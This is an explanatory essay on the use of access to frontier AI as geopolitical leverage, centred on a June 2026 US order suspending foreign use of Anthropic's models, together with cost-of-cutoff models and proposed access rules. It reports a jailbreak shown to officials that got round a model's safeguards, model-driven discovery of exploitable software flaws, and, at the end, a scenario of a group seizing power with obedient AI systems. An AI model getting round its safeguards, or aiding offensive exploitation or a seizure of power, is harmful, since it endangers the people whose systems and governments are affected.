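On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened on social media to impose tariffs and restrict exports of "our Highly Protected Technology and Chips" unless countries removed taxes and regulations that he considered discriminatory against American technology companies. Several governments tax the revenue that large online companies earn from their residents, and most of these companies are American.

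This is the clearest case of a government using AI inputs as a bargaining threat. Trump named the conduct he objected to, the penalty and the way to avoid it. A French tax on online advertising doesn't make a chip in France more dangerous, so he could hardly have called the threat denial. It was also a joint threat in Clayton and colleagues' sense, because a country that kept its tax could lose both export sales and chips.

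The threat had little visible effect. Canada had already dropped its tax in June, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Britain and France still had theirs at the end of 2025, and Washington had not cut off their supply of chips. Doing so would have cost Nvidia sales when the administration wanted the world to buy American AI.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, and offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the public and had classifiers to block dangerous requests.

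The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

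The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a type the department had previously sent to Nvidia but had never used to control access to a running model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models.

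Both grounds were open to doubt. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter also covered every foreigner, while the rule on military intelligence names particular countries. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost Fable 5, sued to have the order struck down.

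On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter allowing "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users around the world regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

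### Two accounts of the danger

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

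The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and said that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

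Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains why the two sides could disagree even if they accepted the same facts. Anthropic's comparison is a strong defence if the test is what a model adds to an adversary's existing abilities, but it is irrelevant if the test is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. The argument for the second, broader test is that a capability cannot be recalled once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But almost every frontier model would fail that test. The department had not published a standard from which companies could tell which test applied.

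Hoefer also mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report came from a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

Politics may have played a part too. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, trace the administration's feud with Anthropic to a contract dispute in which the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. This history gave foreign governments reason to wonder whether their access depended on a quarrel they had no part in, though it doesn't show that the security concern was invented.

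### How allies reacted

President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, made the same complaint. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, found it "baffling" that Washington would loosen controls on chips for China while cutting off its allies.

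The American government had the same fear about its own suppliers. A week before the order, the president had instructed national security agencies in a memorandum to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on. The United States can enforce this through contracts and its own courts, but these are little help to a French ministry when the company is obeying American law.

### Later uses of the power

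Officials soon influenced another company's release without a public order. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that OpenAI said on 26 June it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. The model went first to a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a review of new models, lasting up to 30 days, which it described as voluntary. HSF Kramer doubts that a review is voluntary when a company that displeases officials may face export controls.

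In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the Trump administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

In November the Bureau of Industry and Security turned from models to rented chips with a rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule also puts pressure on governments, because the bureau said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia, for example, now knows what Washington wants and what it might lose by refusing. The rule favours American companies in the five countries it added to the licensing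 list. They can receive chips there without a licence if they file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Whether the June order was coercion

The June order coerced Anthropic. On Sacks's account, officials made a demand, the company refused, and the penalty followed. The danger may have been real, but a justified penalty can still be coercion. Officials lifted the penalty after the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity to the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back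 online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

The order did not coerce foreign states. Washington asked nothing of France or Japan, and neither could have regained access by changing a policy. If officials acted for the reason they gave, the order was meant to deny access to hostile intelligence services, and allies lost access because the letter did not exempt them. The order was also a pure case of the chokepoint effect, which does not require a demand.

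But the order showed every government that Washington could withdraw a model from its allies with one letter on a Friday evening. Before June, a ministry might have thought that Washington lacked the legal power to do this or would need months. That knowledge could help a later attempt at coercion, and an American negotiator could gain from it without mentioning AI. There is no good evidence that officials intended this effect. Rozenshtein thought they wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might shake confidence in American AI.

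Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to AI with access to satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe pay for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

### Cut-offs by China and by companies

China has mostly controlled the export of AI know-how and has not restricted foreigners' use of its models in the same way. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. Its draft controls of October 2026 would cover more AI technology but would not affect model weights that foreigners have already downloaded. Beijing could, however, tell Chinese developers to stop publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski think it might do so if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to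 attack Chinese interests.

Companies also cut customers off on their own authority. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they were based. That month Microsoft ended some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, without a request from the American or Israeli government. The *Guardian* had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

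Other cases resemble the over-compliance of banks. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned it, although neither Microsoft nor Nayara is an EU company. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. Nvidia had put Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible smuggling, on a "no sell" list by June 2025, according to a government statement in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Officials had asked Nvidia for its sales records, so it had good reason to guess what they wanted.

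A customer may not be able to tell whether a company is acting on its own judgement, obeying a secret government letter or trying to avoid receiving one. This makes protest harder, because there may be no government decision to protest against.

### Open-weight models as a way out

The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that any business could download and run. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe all three as responses to American policy. That is plausible for the advertising, but such models take much longer than a day or two to train.

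They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many models, so its customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy. Much of the growth must also have come before the order, and low prices probably explain a good deal of it. Still, the figures suggest that many developers can replace an American model when they want to.

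How much an open-weight model helps depends on the task. If a customer buys 80 per cent of its AI from American companies and they all withdraw, the formula for the cost of a cut-off implies that its costs would rise by half with an elasticity of substitution of 5. An elasticity that high might be realistic for translation or routine programming. With an elasticity of 1.5, costs would rise 25-fold. This is closer to the position of a defender who needs the best available model to find a flaw before an attacker does.

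Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was still far behind the best closed models in cyber security. British and American government institutes tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated company network, it completed a full attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have been able to do less with them. The gap in general ability may be smaller. In September, Mozilla estimated it at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, though Mozilla campaigns for open models.

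An open-weight model also needs chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, one copy takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s, and running the model would take more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run such models for its sensitive work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training its own frontier model would cost billions and still leave it dependent on imported chips. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would still depend on chip suppliers, but a cutoff would take months or years to hurt it rather than hours, which would give it time to negotiate or find other suppliers.

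The United States might also restrict open models. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a statement defending open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it as first published, and they were raising concerns about Chinese models with policymakers that week. Both would gain commercially from limits on those models, whatever the security case for them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the machines to run them, and not to count on downloading a model later. A government that did this would keep its current model if Washington or Beijing restricted distribution, but it might not get later models.

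## What the missing taboo implies for restraint over AI advantage

A government that cannot run the best AI models itself depends on the restraint of the state that controls them. One argument for expecting little restraint compares AI with nuclear weapons:

1. Governments have refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because of a taboo.
2. No taboo restrains economic coercion.
3. A state ahead in AI will use its advantage mainly through economic channels, by granting, pricing and withdrawing access.
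4. A state ahead in AI will therefore lack a restraint that has helped to prevent nuclear war.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it covers only restraint that comes from a taboo. A state without a taboo may still hold back because it fears retaliation, needs its customers or loses in court. The comparison with nuclear weapons is alarming only if the nuclear taboo did much to restrain states and these other restraints are too weak to replace it.

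### Doubts about the premises

Deterrence and limited usefulness would do little to stop a state from cutting off another's access to AI. Few countries could retaliate in kind, and withdrawing a model from a country that relies on it would plainly hurt that country. So even if deterrence or the limited military value of nuclear weapons explains their non-use better than the taboo does, as some scholars argue, it doesn't follow that AI can do without a taboo. T. V. Paul's explanation, that leaders feared for their reputation, applies better to AI, because a state whose companies sell AI to the whole world has a reputation as a supplier to lose.

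Economic coercion as a whole has no taboo, but one could still form against a particular act of coercion. Governments banned gas shells in 1899, before any army had them. Cutting foreigners off from a running AI model is almost as new as gas shells were then, since the American order of June 2026 is the only prominent case. However, American officials have already used their power over models and have reason to value it, unlike the delegates of 1899, who had little to give up. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a de facto licensing system for models, intended to serve what Washington calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

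The claim about economic channels is a forecast and the easiest of the three to doubt. In its favour, AI companies already sell access by the month, and a government can cut off that access without military force. Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that controlling AI's bottlenecks may give states power that does not come directly from military superiority.

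But an AI lead can also produce military superiority. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. A government that had such a model first could break into a rival's networks before anyone fixed the flaws. The US Commerce Department has similar fears about China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on rented chips, lists better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and cyber attacks among the dangers.

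Most governments that have stated a view think the UN Charter's ban on force covers a cyber attack that does as much damage as a bombing. In war, the law also protects hospitals from attack, including cyber attack. A leader that used AI to wreck a power grid would therefore break a firmer rule than one that withdrew a model. But international law has no general ban on spying, such as reading a foreign ministry's email, and states do it constantly. The objection is therefore right that there is more restraint on violent cyber operations, but there is little on the more common ones.

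Military uses of AI can also make economic pressure stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable in cyber security. An ally that Washington refuses loses both a commercial service and part of its defences. No rule on the use of force covers this, because refusing to sell a means of defence isn't an attack.

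### What a cut-off would cost

How far a leader in AI could push other countries depends on what they would lose if it cut them off. Suppose the leader controls 90 per cent of the AI services a country buys, and the elasticity of substitution is 3. The formula for the cost of a cut-off implies that AI services would cost the country 3.16 times as much after it was cut off.

The effect on the whole economy depends on AI's share of total costs. If people buy less AI as it becomes more expensive, so that this share stays fixed, total costs are multiplied by 3.16 raised to the power of the share. Total costs rise by 2.3 per cent if the share is 2 per cent, and by about 26 per cent if it is 20 per cent.

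| AI's share of total costs | Leader controls 50% | Leader controls 90% | Leader controls 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 12% | 26% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 26% | 58% |

In Clayton and colleagues' terms, the leader can extract no more than the loss the target avoids by complying. To avoid a 2.3 per cent rise in costs, a government might drop a tax on American technology companies, but it would hardly give up territory. If costs rise by 26 per cent, the same income buys about a fifth less. Few governments could survive that for long, so as other countries used more AI, the leader could demand far more without making any new threat.

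These figures are only illustrations. If users could not cut back on AI at all, costs would rise by 4.3 and 43 per cent at 90 per cent control. Good substitutes would make these rises smaller. With an elasticity of 5, costs would rise by 12 per cent in a country where AI accounted for 20 per cent of them.

The leader's 90 per cent share is also well above that of any single company today. By Akimitsu's count, use of frontier models is divided among about a dozen providers, with a concentration index near 1,150, below the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. Washington could order all the American providers to withdraw at once, but Chinese open-weight models would remain available.

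### How a growing lead could weaken exit and retaliation

Some researchers think one country's lead in AI could grow until that country hardly needed the others. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether this could happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work. Forethought calls the essay speculative.

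In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. After AGI, a country could turn output into more labour by building computers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy got larger. The essay represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. On this curve, an economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate.

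Two hypothetical blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and don't trade. The larger bloc's share rises to 67 per cent by the time its output has doubled, 86 per cent when it has grown tenfold, and 98 per cent when it has grown a hundredfold. This growth curve eventually implies infinite output, so it can apply only until resources or technology run short.

Countries that trade freely grow as one bloc, which changes what a country needs to outgrow the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output. It thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar shift would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies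 together already produce more than half.

Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much, as Forethought acknowledges. A lead might also fade as rivals copy the technology. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models this contest between a leader and a follower. In the model, better technology leads to wider use, wider use provides lessons that improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the follower sometimes caught up, but sometimes even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. That dominance didn't require AI that improves itself. The results show what could happen if AI could fully replace human labour and companies could deploy it reliably, as the model assumes.

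Sytsma also finds that a follower's countermeasures achieve much more while the gap with the leader is small. Leaving a supplier therefore works best early, when a government has the least evidence that it needs to leave and its current supplier probably offers the best product. If the government waits for a serious threat, its own alternative may be years behind.

Retaliation would weaken for a different reason. A country can retaliate only by withholding something the leader wants, such as labour, materials or customers. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a possible future in which AGI makes most of these unnecessary. Colonial powers depended on the labour and resources of the countries they exploited, but an economy run by AGI might need neither, which would leave poor countries with almost nothing to bargain with.

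A leader whose home economy was growing much faster than the rest would also have less revenue at stake in a cut-off. American AI companies earn a growing part of their revenue abroad, which Woodward and Rogoyski count as a reason not to withdraw service. The June order overrode that interest even though foreign sales still mattered a great deal.

### Why the leader may still need others

For now, a leader in AI needs more from abroad as it expands. According to Akimitsu, one company does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins AI chips and memory into one unit, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The main packaging company, TSMC, is Taiwanese, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. ASML's chip-printing machines come from the Netherlands, and most refined gallium comes from China. Every new data centre adds to the demand for these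 inputs.

AI could also make foreign factories more valuable. Forethought expects AGI to create an abundance of mental work, which is most useful when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and these are mostly outside the United States. In its example, American AI teaches workers in German factories to build better robots. If several AI companies compete for the business, the factory owners might capture most of the gain. The new robots would also be in Germany, where other companies could learn from them.

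A country with such assets can't always risk using them as leverage. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for protection, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. China is freer to retaliate, as it showed with its rare-earth licences in 2025. Timing also favours the leader, because it can withdraw its models within hours, while its data centres would keep running on the chips they have if others cut off its supply. But losing new chips for a year or two might end its lead, and a leader trying to outgrow everyone would have the most to fear from such a delay. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of the Forethought essay *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that even a small nation with a long enough head start could do it, provided that others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo.

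Exit from foreign dependence has been slow so far. In early December President Macron gathered European technology and industrial companies in Paris. According to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026), the French AI company Mistral and ASML agreed to expand computing capacity and plan chip development centres with BMW, but Macron said budgets and timelines were still undecided. Most national AI projects elsewhere also involve foreign partners, usually American.

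Estimates of the cost of European independence come from interested parties. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports that CCIA Europe, a trade body of mainly American companies, puts it at €115 billion over ten years, about six times the EU's own upper estimate. Arthur Mensch, who co-founded Mistral and so has a European alternative to sell, warns that Europe will otherwise get only "second tier export versions". Even the trade body's figure works out at less than 0.1 per cent of the EU's output a year, far below the loss in the mildest 90 per cent case above. But money alone might not buy a competitive model, because the leading laboratories also have experience that newcomers lack.

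For some years, retaliation and exit will probably protect China, and to some extent Europe, from a prolonged and complete cut-off. They do little to protect a country that supplies nothing scarce. If the leading country became able to package its own chips and refine its own minerals at scale, that would be an early sign that these protections were failing more widely.

### Subordination without coercion

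Forethought suggests that a country could gain overwhelming economic power "without breaking any international norms". A company that loses its customers to a better product may go bankrupt, but its competitor hasn't coerced it. Likewise, if American AI does a country's accounting, engineering and medical diagnosis more cheaply than local firms can, those firms will close without anyone making a demand or threatening a penalty.

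The country could still end up subordinate. Its ministers would know what one letter from Washington could do, and might avoid annoying American officials without ever receiving a threat. Hirschman noticed something similar in Bulgaria, where exporters wanted good relations with Germany for their own reasons. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. On that view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and a government can be dependent in the same way on an AI leader that treats it generously.

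A growing gap could subordinate other countries, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that rapid growth could ease tensions and that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict. A country could become much richer while its share of world output fell. It would then be less free to defy the leader but might have fewer reasons to.

The leading country might not outgrow the rest of the world by competing alone. Forethought thinks rivals could copy so much that the leader would need a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The leader's government would have to refuse profitable foreign sales and guard new techniques closely. Forethought thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Those controls would deny technology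 to authoritarian countries rather than coerce them.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is incomplete because, even if every government observed a strict taboo on economic coercion, the country leading in AI could withhold its technology from others until they were too weak to resist it. Restraining the most consequential use of an AI lead would require limits on withholding technology, and governments agree even less on those limits than on limits to coercion.

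Space is a partial exception. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and Forethought suggests that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by capturing the rest. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states from claiming the moon or other bodies in space as territory. Governments disagree about whether the treaty prevents companies from keeping what they extract there.

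### Proposed rules on access

Woodward and Rogoyski propose several rules for access to AI. A state that controls frontier models would publish its criteria for restricting access, consult its allies before imposing restrictions, and exempt those allies or offer them a remedy. In allied countries, national cyber-security agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to cyber attacks would keep priority access even if others lost theirs. The table compares four such rules with the four features that made nuclear restraint strong.

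| Rule | Is a breach easy to recognise? | Would people find it repugnant? | Is there a record of keeping it? | What would the breaker lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Only if the criteria are specific | No | No record for models | Customers' trust, perhaps a lawsuit |
| Notice period | Yes | Hardly | Mixed | Customers' trust |
| Guaranteed access for allies | Yes, if the allies are named | Allies would feel betrayed | Broken in June 2026 | Allies' cooperation on chips |
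| Protection for hospitals and cyber defence | Yes, if the users are named | Yes, if patients died | Hardly any | Probably the most |

Published criteria would let companies and governments see what puts their access at risk, but criteria can be so broad that they permit almost anything. The November rule on rented chips is public and sets an exact limit, but it also lets the commerce secretary add countries to the licensing list. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including a lower standing in the whole American export-control system. The rule also removed the published control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, but the government can still restrict a company by letter.

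A notice period is easy to check. In June Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while the November rule gave data centres 90 days. Officials can reasonably object that long notice would give a hostile user time to exploit a dangerous model, much as Russia could have moved its reserves if the allies had announced a freeze in advance. To address this, they could promise notice only for known customers and keep the power to act at once against suspected attackers.

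A guarantee for allies would protect the countries whose cooperation the United States most needs. It would need a clear list, which can leave out even close partners. Under the November rule, for example, Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status open to companies in Taiwan and many allied countries. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without separate approval. Unlike a taboo, the guarantee would only forbid cutting off allies, leaving all other countries exposed.

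Withdrawing AI that protects hospitals or supports cyber defence comes closest to the kind of act that people find repugnant. The Security Council's exemption of humanitarian aid from asset freezes is a model for protecting these uses. But a tool that finds flaws in a hospital's network would also help an attacker, so officials couldn't simply exempt defensive tasks. They would have to approve named users, which would let them choose whom to favour and give them a reason to monitor those users. Deaths might also be hard to attribute to the withdrawal, because if criminals disabled a hospital that had lost its best defensive model, the government that withdrew the model would blame the criminals.

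None of these rules would be a taboo, and even the best would depend mainly on potential violators' fear of losing customers and allies. That fear may be enough to make the rules useful. Nixon seems to have refrained from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam because of other people's objections rather than his own.

MacCarthy suggests addressing the reason for restrictions instead. A neutral technical body would set safety standards covering cyber security, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and approved auditors would test models from every country against them. Governments could then allow foreign models that passed. This would make it harder to present a political cut-off as a safety measure, provided Washington and Beijing both trusted the tests.

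Even modest cooperation has been difficult. In autumn 2026 France asked the G7 to set up a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (UA.News, 2026), citing Politico Europe, reports that the United States declined to join a statement with the other six members. An unnamed White House official called the plan vague and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. France intended to try again in December. If the United States won't join a working group, it is unlikely to accept limits on its power to withdraw models any time soon.

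### The case for keeping a free hand

Some people oppose such limits because they see a democratic lead in AI as a safeguard. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster after AGI, because they can force higher savings or ignore environmental rules. That could shift power decisively away from democracies. On this view, a democracy that promised not to withhold its technology would give up its best protection, and a rival might break the same promise as soon as it took the lead.

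The freedom to restrict access to AI could also be useful for safety. If a model turned out to help people make biological weapons, a government would want to stop its use immediately. A country leading in AI could offer others access in return for good conduct, such as accepting inspections of dangerous laboratories.

The first difficulty with this case is that rivals will react. In *The Age of Strategic Exclusion*, Gill-Tiney (2026) studied disputes involving rising powers between 1816 and 2010. When a state tried to dominate a smaller country or territory and shut other major powers out, the probability of violent conflict with one of them rose by 12.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 4.7 per cent. He thinks that the immediate loss is seldom worth a war, but that rivals fear what would follow if they accepted it. Japan's attacks in December 1941 were partly a response to exclusion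 from British imperial markets and American oil.

His figures concern territory, and it's uncertain how far they apply to software. States that seek exclusive control may also already be more inclined to fight. Still, China could reasonably read an open-ended effort to keep it from AGI as a sign of worse to come. Gill-Tiney would still deny rivals what materially strengthens their armed forces, but he would address other vulnerabilities by building up supplies at home and would carefully limit any exclusion.

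Denial may also gain less time than its supporters hope. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. It recommends spending more on repairing software and less on restricting access, which it says concentrates power in a few companies and agencies. But six months could matter a great deal if AI were improving itself quickly, and defenders could use the time to fix flaws.

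A leader that wants to stay ahead also needs allies, and they need some assurance. If a bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow its rivals, the United States can't currently form one alone. Forethought points out that members of such a bloc might fear for their own position. Once 51 of 100 equal partners had outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, but the June order gave allies a reason to doubt that. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, observes that the brief shutdown strengthened Europe's desire for its own AI. MacCarthy argues that it will also be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models if American ones might become unavailable overnight.

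A promise to allies and hospitals would therefore reduce the United States' lead over China only a little, and might help to preserve it. It would do nothing for countries outside the bloc. They would have to trust the leading country to stay democratic and use its power well, which Forethought gives them reason to doubt. It thinks the United States in its current form probably lacks the coordination to outgrow the rest of the world, but that a small group might do so after seizing power in a coup and using obedient AI systems to run the government.
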